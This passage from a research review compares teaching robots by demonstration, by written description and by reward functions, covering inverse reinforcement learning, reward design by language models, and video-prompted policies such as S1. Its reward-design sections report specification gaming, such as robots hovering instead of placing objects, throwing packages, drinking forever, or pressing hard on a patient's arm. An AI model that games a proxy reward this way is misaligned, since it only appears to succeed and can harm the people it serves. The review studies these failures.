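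Kamale and Berenson tested PDDL-ART on six simulated tasks in engine maintenance and cooking, the longest with 37 actions. Using GPT-5.5, it produced a plan that matched the demonstrated task in 93.3% of 60 trials. The same model succeeded in 78.3% of trials when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plan without PDDL. Most of PDDL-ART's advantage came from the checks. The first versions of the PDDL succeeded in only 55% of trials, less often than the plans written without it, and the checks made before running the robot raised this to 76.7%. On the oil change, success rose from 0% to 30% with those checks and to 90% with all the checks.

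The experiment shows less about learning a goal from a demonstration, because the model's text input already specified what counted as success. An earlier system that wrote PDDL from text alone succeeded in 6.7% of trials with GPT-o3, compared with 80% for PDDL-ART. Kamale and Berenson think the images probably account for much of the difference, but the two systems also check their work in different ways, and the experiment did not include a test of PDDL-ART without the demonstration. The rules cover only the predicates and actions the model found in one demonstration, so a related task may need a new set.

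The checks can introduce errors, since the model may misjudge an image and change something that was right. On the longest task, the planner found a plan in nine trials with the later checks, down from ten without them, although more of the plans then matched the demonstration.

### Goals outside the language

The diagonal layouts show what happens when a language lacks a necessary term. PARCC can express that the square is north and east of the triangle, but it has no term for "at 45 degrees". If a randomly placed square is north of the triangle half the time, the chance of this happening in all five layouts is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so the program would keep the rule about north. It would keep the rule about east for the same reason. With the triangle at (1, 1), a planner could then satisfy both rules by putting the square at (4, 3), which is off the diagonal. Every demonstration would fit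 the inferred rules, and nothing in the output would indicate that a condition was missing.

The other methods have the same weakness. In the dinner-table experiment, the designers had already defined the correct position of each piece, so the program had to infer only which conditions and orderings applied. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searches a much larger range of rules, but still builds them from a small number of predefined predicates. Roy and Huang's guarantee of finding the right rule holds only if that rule is among the candidates. PDDL-ART is more flexible because it can invent predicates, but it cannot use numerical quantities, or actions that are not on its list. It could represent that the robot must pour oil into the engine, but not how much.

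Adding more terms to a language helps, but it lengthens the search and gives the program more rules that might fit the demonstrations by accident. PARCC currently ignores any pattern that even one demonstration breaks, so its designers would like to add preferences to its strict rules.

Before a program could search for a rule that describes a way of moving or a style of folding, someone would have to choose the true-or-false statements that distinguish a good performance from a bad one. Those statements may be what the person cannot put into words.

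## How does learning from demonstrations compare with writing or learning a reward?

A logical rule can only accept or reject a performance, but a reward function can also give partial credit, which makes it useful for practice. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries many actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Nobody has to show the robot how to do the task, but it needs a reward that matches the goal. Getting one has proved difficult, whether a person or a language model writes it or a computer infers it from demonstrations.

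### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The reward closest to what people want is often 1 for success and 0 for anything else. But a robot that starts by moving at random may never succeed, so every attempt scores 0 and it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore reward things they can measure along the way, such as how close the gripper is to an object or how high the object is off the table.

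A robot can score well on these stand-ins without doing the task. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to hover near a target forever instead of putting the object down. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that has to push a heavy package to a target. If most of the reward is for the package arriving, the robot may learn to throw it.

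Designers usually handle such problems by training a policy, watching what it does and changing the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design rewards for a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and gets a point for each one on which it is not hungry, which requires having just eaten. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants, 17 of them PhD students, all had some background in reinforcement learning. They had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of four numbers, one for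 each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The game's own score, 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, would have worked as a reward, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants used something more elaborate. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had a best policy that solved the task, compared with only 47% when the two were in opposite corners.

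Most participants rated how good each state was without considering how the points would add up. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that keeps drinking collects about 0.3 × 200 = 60 points without ever eating. If it went to the food and became thirsty there, it would lose up to a point per step on the way back to the water. The best policy under this reward was therefore to drink forever, which scores zero in the actual game.

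Booth and colleagues also found that people overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm or its settings. Of 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, an algorithm reached a total score of 138,092 over training with a participant's discarded reward and 1,031 with the final one.

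This test for overfitting is lenient because it requires only one of three algorithms, but a larger experiment without participants also suggested overfitting. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed the algorithm's learning rate or how heavily it discounted future rewards and ranked them again. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward that worked well under one setting was hardly more likely than any other to work well under another. These results all come from one simple game, though, and the participants had only an hour.

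*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, because designers usually have particular training situations in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the robot considers other goals the designer might have had and plans cautiously. The drop from 83% to 47% in Hungry Thirsty supports this approach, since many rewards that were right for the easy layout were wrong for the hard one.

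### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the trial and error. The system gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code, and had it write 16 reward functions. It trained a policy with each one, kept the best reward function, and sent GPT-4 a summary of how each part of that reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 new versions. The system ran five separate searches of five rounds each, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task.

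Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. But it chose among candidate rewards using each benchmark's measure of success, so someone had already put the goal into code. It also needed a simulator fast enough for hundreds of training runs. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model revises the robot's program after a single trial, with no reinforcement learning. This takes much less computation but performs somewhat worse on tasks that benefit from long training.

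A measure of success may also ignore how the robot succeeds. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues gave GPT-5 videos of each trained policy so that it could check the behaviour against the instruction. Their system, RDA, breaks the instruction into steps, scores each step from the video, and rewrites the reward to fix what went wrong. They compared it with Eureka, using GPT-5 for both, on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Another model, GPT-4.1, watched the final videos and rated how well they followed the instruction:

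| Reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: followed instruction | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: followed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

Eureka's humanoid often threw the package. RDA's also took a shortcut at first, pushing the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the contact of whichever hand was touching less, so the robot earned nothing for pushing unless both hands were on the package. Over the search, the rating for this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the package had been reaching the target almost from the start. Since a vision-language model both guided RDA and graded it, the ratings may miss faults that such models tend to overlook.

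*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these systems with the same amount of training. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and RDA did best on the humanoid tasks. The other differences were mostly small. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, including simple ones such as summarising the feedback for the language model.

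They also watched what the high-scoring policies did. In humanoid walking and crawling, nine policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two raters, who both co-wrote the paper, found all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

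According to the paper, task descriptions usually state what to achieve but omit much of how to achieve it. A demonstration of someone walking shows both, but a video of someone scratching an arm would not show how hard they pressed.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids writing a reward by inferring one from demonstrations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to work out how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes. They described each route with 22 numbers, called features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. If f is the list of features and θ is a list of weights, the reward for a route is the weighted sum θ·f. The model gives each route the probability

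P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions would match the drivers' average features. This one has the maximum entropy, which means that it spreads the probability as evenly as the match allows and adds no other preferences.

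Inverse planning uses a similar formula but applies it to one action at a time, which can give different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them begin with the same road. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that first divides the probability equally between the two opening roads gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each.

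To find the weights, the computer repeatedly adjusts θ in the direction of

average features of the demonstrated routes − average features expected from the model

Suppose two routes differ only in that one has a hard left turn, and drivers take that route on 20% of trips. With a weight of 0 for hard left turns, the model predicts 50%, so the computer lowers the weight until the prediction is 20%. This happens at about −1.39, because exp(−1.39) / (1 + exp(−1.39)) ≈ 0.2. Once the model's average features match the drivers', its routes do as well on average as theirs under the drivers' true reward, even if its weights differ, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

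Each round of fitting requires working out how someone with the current weights would behave. The computer first works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn at each junction, then forwards from the start to find how often the driver would use each road. Pittsburgh's network had more than 300,000 road segments, so Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only reasonably good routes. A road map shows where each turn leads. When a robot has no such model of its surroundings, each round may require training a new policy.

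The model learned from roughly 1,850 taxi trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. The researchers could also express each weight as seconds of driving time, which made the weights easy to interpret. The 2008 method is only approximate for tasks in which actions have random results. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a later version, based on causal entropy, as the most popular form at that time.

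The features limit what the computer can infer. On the board with the diagonal layouts, the features might be how far the square is above the triangle and how far it is to the right. No weighted sum of these two distances is highest exactly on the diagonal. Someone would have to add a feature such as the difference between the two distances, and they would already need some idea of the goal to choose it.

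### Why the reward stays ambiguous

Even with the right features and unlimited demonstrations, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. So does adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each reward shrinks for every step the agent has to wait for it. Φ can assign any number to each state, as long as it is zero where the task ends.

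Take a corridor of three cells. The agent starts in cell 1, and the task ends when it reaches cell 3. The original reward is 1 for entering cell 3 and 0 for any other move, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 in cell 2 and 0 in the other cells:

| Behaviour | Original reward | Doubled | With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from cell 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Move from cell 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
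| Move from cell 2 to 3 | 1 | 2 | −9 |
| Total for going straight to cell 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Total for going back to cell 1 once on the way | 0.729 | 1.458 | 0.729 |

With the rewards in the last column, going straight to cell 3 still earns 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9, the same as before, even though the column appears to reward reaching the middle and punish finishing. Going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever earns nothing, because each gain of 9 is followed by a loss of 10, which discounting reduces to 9. In general, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

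Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what a learner cannot determine about the reward, even from unlimited demonstrations. When the demonstrator always acts optimally, any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits the demonstrations. When the demonstrator makes random slips and the learner knows β, the learner can also infer the size of the rewards, because doubling the rewards would make slips rarer. It still cannot infer Φ. The remaining ambiguity does not matter if the robot only uses the reward to find the best policy in the same environment, from the same starting points.

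The ambiguity can matter once the effects of actions change. Suppose the floor becomes slippery, and one time in ten a step from cell 2 towards cell 3 sends the agent back to cell 1. The agent never slipped in the demonstrations, so they do not constrain the reward for slipping. If the learned reward for slipping were −100, stepping towards the goal would be worth about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, and the agent would do better never to try. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward would still be harmless, because the terms cancel on a slippery floor too.

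Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in a new environment, a reward that fits all the demonstrations could give that action any average value there. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, as in the slipping example, and the result describes the worst case. An algorithm that gave unseen events a reward of 0 would cope with the slippery corridor, but because of its design rather than anything in the demonstrations. Demonstrations from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

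### Rewards from images and videos

A vision-language model can judge a robot's progress from images, so nobody has to choose features. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) starts with an instruction such as "open the drawer" and no demonstrations. As the robot practises, the system collects images of its attempts and uses a vision-language model to judge which of two images is closer to the goal. It rates the images from these comparisons, much as chess players are rated from their games, so one mistaken judgement changes a rating only a little. The image with the highest rating becomes the current target. Another network turns each image into 16 numbers, and the robot's reward increases as the numbers for its current image get closer to those for the target.

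Across seven simulated tasks, GoalLadder reached an average success rate of about 95%, compared with 45% for the best competing method. It needed about 4,500 comparisons for each robot-arm task. On the drawer task, it beat a policy trained with the benchmark's hand-written reward. That policy sometimes learned to reach the handle but not to pull it. GoalLadder works only when a single image can show whether the robot has reached the goal, so it could not distinguish a cap that had been removed and replaced from one that had never been touched, or learn a style of walking.

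Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested how well 22 vision-language models could score robots' attempts at tasks from 1 to 5, using 2,831 recordings of real robots. None did well on every kind of task. Reinforcement learning depends on accurate scores. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it. The team then trained two smaller models on 45,000 scored recordings. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Their two models ranked first and fourth of the 22, and on a real robot, the larger one came closer to the results of human scoring than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. The comparison dates from January 2026, before the current generation of general models.

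Other systems learn the reward from videos of the task:

- *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns how far apart in time two frames of a video are, and rewards the robot for moving towards later ones. It outperformed hand-written rewards but has trouble with movements that go back and forth, probably because later frames then look like earlier ones.
- *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a reward based on how objects move in videos of people. With ten demonstrations and an hour of practice in the real world, a robot improved at a task by itself.

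FLORA, a system by Xu, Sun and colleagues, learns a readable reward program from five visual demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects and measures their positions relative to one another, so that the camera angle and background matter less. A language model writes the program, which estimates progress from these positions, and a separate search sets its numerical values, such as distance thresholds.

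FLORA then uses the estimated progress as Φ, which addresses the hovering problem. Suppose Φ is 10 just above the target and γ is 0.9. If the reward were Φ, the robot would earn 10 points for every step it hovered. With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), it loses 1 point per step, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. But this reward also cancels earlier gains when the robot loses progress, so a robot that drops the object at the last moment ends up with almost the same total as one that never picked it up. FLORA therefore also gives lasting credit for milestones.

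In tests on a real robot arm, the same reward program worked without retraining when Xu, Sun and colleagues changed the objects, their positions or the camera angle. But the guarantee that the added terms leave the best policy unchanged applies to an underlying reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. That reward still requires a way to detect success, and the guarantee is useful only to the extent that the detection is accurate.

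### Practice and prior training

A learned reward can let a robot do better than its demonstrator. In the example with two routes, drivers took the one with the hard left turn 20% of the time, but a system that maximised the learned reward would never take it. This is an improvement if those trips were mistakes, but not if the drivers had good reasons that the features left out, such as roadworks. Practice can also produce skills that nobody demonstrated. A simulated hand learned to spin a pen rapidly through a combination of Eureka's rewards and training in stages of increasing difficulty.

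Using a concept vector or a demonstration in the prompt requires no trial and error on the new task, which is a big advantage when practice could break something or hurt someone. But both methods depend on what the model can already do, while practice can add new abilities if some of the robot's attempts score higher than others.

The two approaches also tend to fail differently. When a frozen model is given a goal beyond its abilities, it often does something familiar instead. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, so longer training can worsen the effects of a flaw in the reward. Developers can combine the approaches by training a policy on demonstrations and then improving it with a reward, as Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues did in their simulated experiments.

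The table below compares what the methods require and how they fail. It does not rank their success rates because Netanyahu and colleagues did not compare concept vectors with learned rewards on the same demonstrations.

| Method | Data for a new task | Computation | Readability | Transfer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | None, but an expert's time | A training run for each version | Readable code with consequences that are hard to foresee | Often poor outside the situations the designer had in mind | The agent scores well on a stand-in, such as drinking without eating |
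| Reward written by a language model | A description, the simulator's code, and a success measure or visual judge | From 20 training runs per search (RDA) to about 400 per task (Eureka) | As above | Usually requires training a new policy | The robot gets the right result in the wrong way |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations and a choice of features | Planning or policy training in every round | Good with a few named features | Works for new destinations on the same map, but has no general guarantee if actions have new effects | The reward is wrong for events that nobody demonstrated |
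| Visual judgement (GoalLadder) | An instruction and about 4,500 comparisons | Model queries and policy training | People can view the target image but not easily interpret the distance | A new goal requires a new search | One image cannot show whether the robot has succeeded |
| Reward program from videos (FLORA) | Five demonstrations and a way to detect success | A search for the program, then policy training | Readable code | Worked with new positions, objects and camera angles | The program misses anything that motion does not show, such as force |
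| Concept vector | 2 to 10 demonstrations, plus a suitable pretrained model | One to two hours of search, with no practice | Poor | Works from new starting states and sometimes in combination with known concepts | The goal is outside the model's range |
| Demonstration in the prompt | Usually one to five demonstrations, plus a suitable pretrained model | Little or none before the robot acts | People can see the example but not how the model interprets it | Often works with new positions, less reliably with new objects or sizes | The robot copies irrelevant details or performs a familiar task instead |

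## Does showing a task work better than describing it?

Small experiments have given conflicting answers. Netanyahu and colleagues' frozen model arranged shapes correctly far more often with vectors learned from five layouts than with a written description, but Patel and colleagues' robot folded sweaters more reliably when given the name of the fold than when given a demonstration. Both experiments covered only a few tasks, and each model had little training data for interpreting the kind of prompt that did worse. In the box-packing study, people's layouts followed rules that their descriptions left out.

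In 2026, the robotics company Skild AI ran a much larger comparison of two kinds of policy trained on up to 100,000 hours of the same data. *Introducing S1*, published that August, reports the results.

### The S1 model

S1 is a robot model that takes its task from a video. In training, only a demonstration specifies the task, and it may come from a different scene, camera angle or body, such as a person's. Skild AI showed S1 doing four tasks that were not in its training data: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The tasks take up to ten minutes and involve dozens of steps, far longer than GEN-1.5's tasks. For the plant, someone recorded one first-person video, and the robot started work 11 minutes after the recording began.

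The robot also flipped a pancake. The company's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Wessling that the team then searched its training data for examples of flipping and found none (*Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, 2026). He said the system was not quite ready for people's homes.

To compare showing with telling, Skild AI trained policies on a filtered part of its data, in amounts from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. Some received a video as the prompt and others received text. The data, the computation and the architecture were the same, apart from the part of the network that reads the prompt. The company reports these success rates:

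| Tasks | Training data | Video prompt | Text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Unseen | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

On the seen tasks, video overtook text as the training data grew. Skild AI attributes text's early lead to policies overfitting to details of the demonstrations, as Patel and colleagues did with their sweater results.

The figures, including the 66% for video-prompted robots on unseen tasks, are success rates for single steps, not whole tasks. When a robot failed at a step, a person corrected the scene so that it could attempt the next one, and every step got a score. If a task had ten steps and each succeeded 66% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all ten without help in 1.6% of attempts. The real figure may be a good deal higher because some tasks and steps are easier than others, but the company does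 not report it. Nor does it report how many tasks or trials the averages cover.

### Why the video may have helped

Skild AI gives two main reasons. The first is that an instruction usually allows many ways of doing a task, while a demonstration picks one. Paxton makes a similar argument with the request "put away the groceries", which leaves out where the milk goes and whether the jars should stand against one side of the fridge. (He does describe the jars perfectly well in words, so the problem is what people leave out of a short request.)

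The second reason applies to unseen tasks. Potting a plant may consist mostly of familiar movements in an unfamiliar order, and a video shows that order directly. The company adds that a text-prompted policy can't connect the word "flip" to a movement if its training data contained no flipping, whereas a video shows how the spatula moves.

A test by Skild AI gives some support to the first reason. The company took one familiar task that varied little in the training data and changed the scene in stages. It moved the objects by 15 and then 30 centimetres, replaced them with different objects that serve the same purpose, and finally placed everything so that the robot had to do half its actions with the other arm. At that last stage, the text-prompted policy's success rate fell by up to three times as much as the video-prompted policy's. The company attributes this to the user being able to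 give the video-prompted policy a video with a plan that suits the new scene.

The experimenters then varied how much the scene differed from the video. S1 handled moved and replaced objects, but its performance dropped substantially when the scene required the other arm, and therefore a different plan from the one shown. The policy had evidently taken both the method and the result from the video, which hurts performance when the scene rules out that method, though it helps otherwise.

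S1 did sometimes depart sensibly from its demonstration. In one video, a person watered a plant with a watering can, and the robot used a cup of water because that was all it had. In another, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but the robot handled the egg with a controlled movement. Skild AI concludes that S1 treats a demonstration as a goal rather than simply reproducing the movement. These are individual examples, and they involve smaller changes than switching arms.

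### One video or hundreds of training demonstrations

A user who cannot get a text-prompted policy to do a new task can also fine-tune it. Skild AI did this with between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by operating the robot remotely. By interpolating between its measurements, the company estimated that the fine-tuned policy needed about 380 demonstrations to match the 66% that S1 achieved from a single video. With 2,000 demonstrations, the policy reached 86%.

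One video is much easier to provide than 380 demonstrations, but anyone who needs a robot to do the same job every day may prefer the 86%. This part of the study also provides little evidence about how well descriptions work, since the fine-tuned policy had learned the new task from demonstrations too. The text only specified which task to perform.

*Any2Act* (2026), which describes another system that takes demonstrations as prompts, argues more cautiously that a demonstration specifies the task but cannot supply a skill that the policy lacks. Before tests in simulators, or with soft or jointed objects that the training data did not cover, its developers fine-tuned all the demonstration-prompted policies on a small set of examples from the same setting. The pancake example does not necessarily contradict this argument, because S1 may have separately learned to slide a tool under something,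 lift it and turn the wrist. In *Physical Self-Play* (2026), Skild AI accepts a different limit. It expects models like S1, which learn from human data, to do no better than people unless they also practise by themselves.

### Was the comparison fair to words?

The S1 study used the kind of text prompts that ordinary instruction-following policies receive. Skild AI did not test long, precise descriptions of the same tasks. It argues that for a new combination of steps "there may be no concise instruction". That is probably true, but someone could still write a page-long description of how to pot a plant. Xu and Wu's robots did better when the instructions listed every step, and better still when they received the steps one at a time. It is unclear whether the text-prompted policy in the S1 study received one instruction for the whole task or a new one for each step.

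A page of instructions might not have helped this policy, because a network trained on short instructions may not be able to follow long ones. A fairer test would be to train one policy on videos and another on detailed written descriptions of the same videos. Until someone does this, the gap between 66% and 9% shows that video is the better way to prompt policies trained as these were, but we don't know how much of the gap comes from the limits of language.

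An academic comparison suggests the same difficulty. In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) filmed people doing ten tabletop tasks and tested robots on them in a matching simulation. Two versions of pi0.5 received frames from the video, and another received a text instruction that a vision-language model had written after watching it. Averaged over the ten tasks, the video versions succeeded in about 50% of trials and the text version in 19%. With irrelevant objects on the table, the success rates were about 44% and 16%.

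None of these goals, which included pushing a cube, closing a drawer and putting a bowl on a plate, was hard to describe. The text version closed the drawer in 88% of trials but put the bowl on the plate in only 2%. SeeDo, a system that also turns the video into text but gives it to a planner, succeeded at the bowl task 71% of the time, compared with 32% and 47% for the two video versions. A written instruction was therefore enough for that task with the right software. However, SeeDo could attempt only five of the ten tasks, and when there were irrelevant objects on the table, the video versions beat it on the bowl task as well.

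Unusual objects are harder to describe. RAI Institute's *Show, Don't Tell* says that people can spend minutes or even hours trying to describe a custom part well enough for a robot to recognise it. The institute's system instead watches which objects a person handles and trains a detector for them within minutes. The institute reports that these detectors found the objects more accurately than the best vision-language models and helped robots succeed at their tasks more often.

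### When people teach people

People have a lifetime of practice with both words and demonstrations, so experiments on human teaching avoid the problem of a learner trained mostly on one. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people online to play a game. Each screen held 20 objects of eight kinds, which were squares or triangles, blue or pink, and solid or hollow. Some kinds earned a point and the others lost one.

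The learner had eight seconds to collect objects whose values only the teacher could see. Only the learner's play counted toward the pair's score. Afterwards, the teacher either typed messages or played the same screen while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner said which of the eight kinds of object were good.

The simplest rules, such as "blue is good", used one feature. Harder rules, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", combined two, and the hardest used all three. Among the 208 pairs that finished, learners knew more about the rule when the teacher had used words rather than demonstrations, and the gap widened as the rules got harder. Sumers and colleagues' coefficients imply that words multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the middle ones and 3.6 for the hardest.

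The eight kinds of object show why words work better than demonstrations for abstract rules. Suppose the teacher collects one of each of the four good kinds. The other four could each still be good or bad, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit what the learner has seen. The learner can narrow these down by noticing what the teacher avoided, but a teacher with only eight seconds also leaves many good objects behind. A sentence of six or seven words narrows the 16 rules to one.

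Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple. For example, if the teacher collected mostly triangles, they might decide that triangles were good and everything else was bad. The evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.045), but the difference is expected if learners have a prior that favours simple rules.

In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, some of the teachers could see which objects were good but not their shape, colour or fill. When these teachers wrote messages, they had to refer to places on the screen, with phrases such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Such messages were little use on the next screen, which had different objects, and the learners who received them learned much less about the harder rule. Even with the simplest rule, these learners scored fewer points over the whole game than learners who watched demonstrations.

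Demonstrations were just as effective whether or not the teacher could see the features. In 75% of them, the teacher got the highest possible score. To do this, a teacher needs to know which objects are good but not why, much as someone can recognise a good flower arrangement without being able to explain it. But with the harder rule, teachers who knew the features and could describe them in words did better than any who demonstrated. People who taught that rule by demonstration found the game easy, while their learners found it hard.

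The game favoured words in some respects. Its rules used features with everyday names, and it required no physical skill. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, sport and medical procedures rely heavily on demonstration despite having large technical vocabularies. But learners in the game could not ask questions, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs did to arrive at short names for their tangrams.

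People also remember demonstrations better than descriptions. In *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions*, participants recalled 62% of a series of actions and objects after watching someone perform them, and 48% after hearing them described. A robot that keeps the whole instruction in its input does not have to remember it, so this is a poor reason to expect robots to learn better from demonstrations.

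### Using words to say what matters

In ordinary teaching, people talk while they demonstrate, and what they say affects what the learner copies. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes research in which adults showed children a task that included unnecessary actions. Children copied those actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing "this is how she always does it".

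*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The shortest route passes over a laptop, so the user guides the arm around it, on the side nearer to a person. This demonstration could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or move in curves. The instruction "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid, but combined with the movement it points to the laptop.

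Masked IRL turns this into a reward function in three steps:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstrated route and the shortest route between the same two points. It looks for a fuller instruction that would explain the difference, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
2. GPT-4o reads the fuller instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Here, these are the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The list of marks is called a mask.
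3. The computer trains a neural network to predict rewards from the scene and the instruction. It uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with an added penalty if irrelevant numbers affect the reward.

For a state s and an irrelevant number j, the penalty is

|r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

where r is the predicted reward and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to number j. If shifting the person changes the reward from −2 to −1.4, the penalty is 0.6, and training pushes that difference towards zero. Shifting the laptop carries no penalty because its position is supposed to matter. The computer adds up the penalties, multiplies the total by a constant and adds it to the usual training loss.

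A simpler method would be to delete the irrelevant numbers, but a language model sometimes marks the wrong ones. When Hwang and colleagues deleted numbers according to GPT-4o's masks, the learned rewards were poor. A penalty does less damage because the network can still use a wrongly marked number if that improves the fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty.

Simulated users could like, dislike or ignore each of five things: closeness to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. This makes 242 possible preferences, leaving out the user who ignores everything. The experimenters tested how often a learned reward correctly identified which of two routes the user would prefer. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A method that used the instruction only as an extra input to the network needed up to 4.7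 times as much data for comparable results.

In another test, the experimenters used deliberately vague instructions. Some left out the object, as in "Stay close", and others gave only the object, as in "Table". GPT-5's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Random guesses would be right a third of the time when the object was missing, since there were three to choose from, and half the time when only the object was given. On unseen preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the right route 21.4% more often than the other method did with vague ones. This probably overstates the benefit a little, because the experimenters ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate round, which they could identify only because they knew what each user wanted.

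The experimenters also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided a real robot arm. They then tested the learned rewards on new preferences without further training. The gap between the chosen route and the best available one was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL's rewards than with the other method's.

These preferences could all be stated in a short sentence, and the 19 numbers covered everything that mattered. The experiments therefore show that words can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but not that the method can learn a goal nobody can describe. If a user cared about how smoothly the arm moved, none of the 19 numbers would measure it, so GPT-4o would have no relevant number to mark.

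### Other ways to combine the two

A robot can also receive both a sentence and a video while it works. In *RoboDemo*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note that "place the object on the plate" does not specify the direction of approach or how to grip the object. A video shows both, but it cannot show how far the robot has got in the task after dropping something. *RoboDemo* therefore keeps a fixed memory for the reference video and a separate one that it updates after each of the robot's actions.

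When nobody has recorded a video, the system uses the written instruction and the first camera image to find a suitable recording in its training data. On familiar tasks from the Imitator Game benchmark, it succeeded 90.0% of the time with these retrieved recordings and 89.5% with videos of people. A short instruction and an image were therefore enough to find a useful demonstration when the training data contained one.

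*Teaching Robots with Show and Tell* (Murray, Gupta and Cakmak) presents ShowTell, an earlier system that writes a robot program from both a demonstration and a description of the task. It was designed for demonstrations that involve loops and conditions, such as repeating a step for every object of a certain kind. On real robots, it outperformed a system based on GPT-4V.

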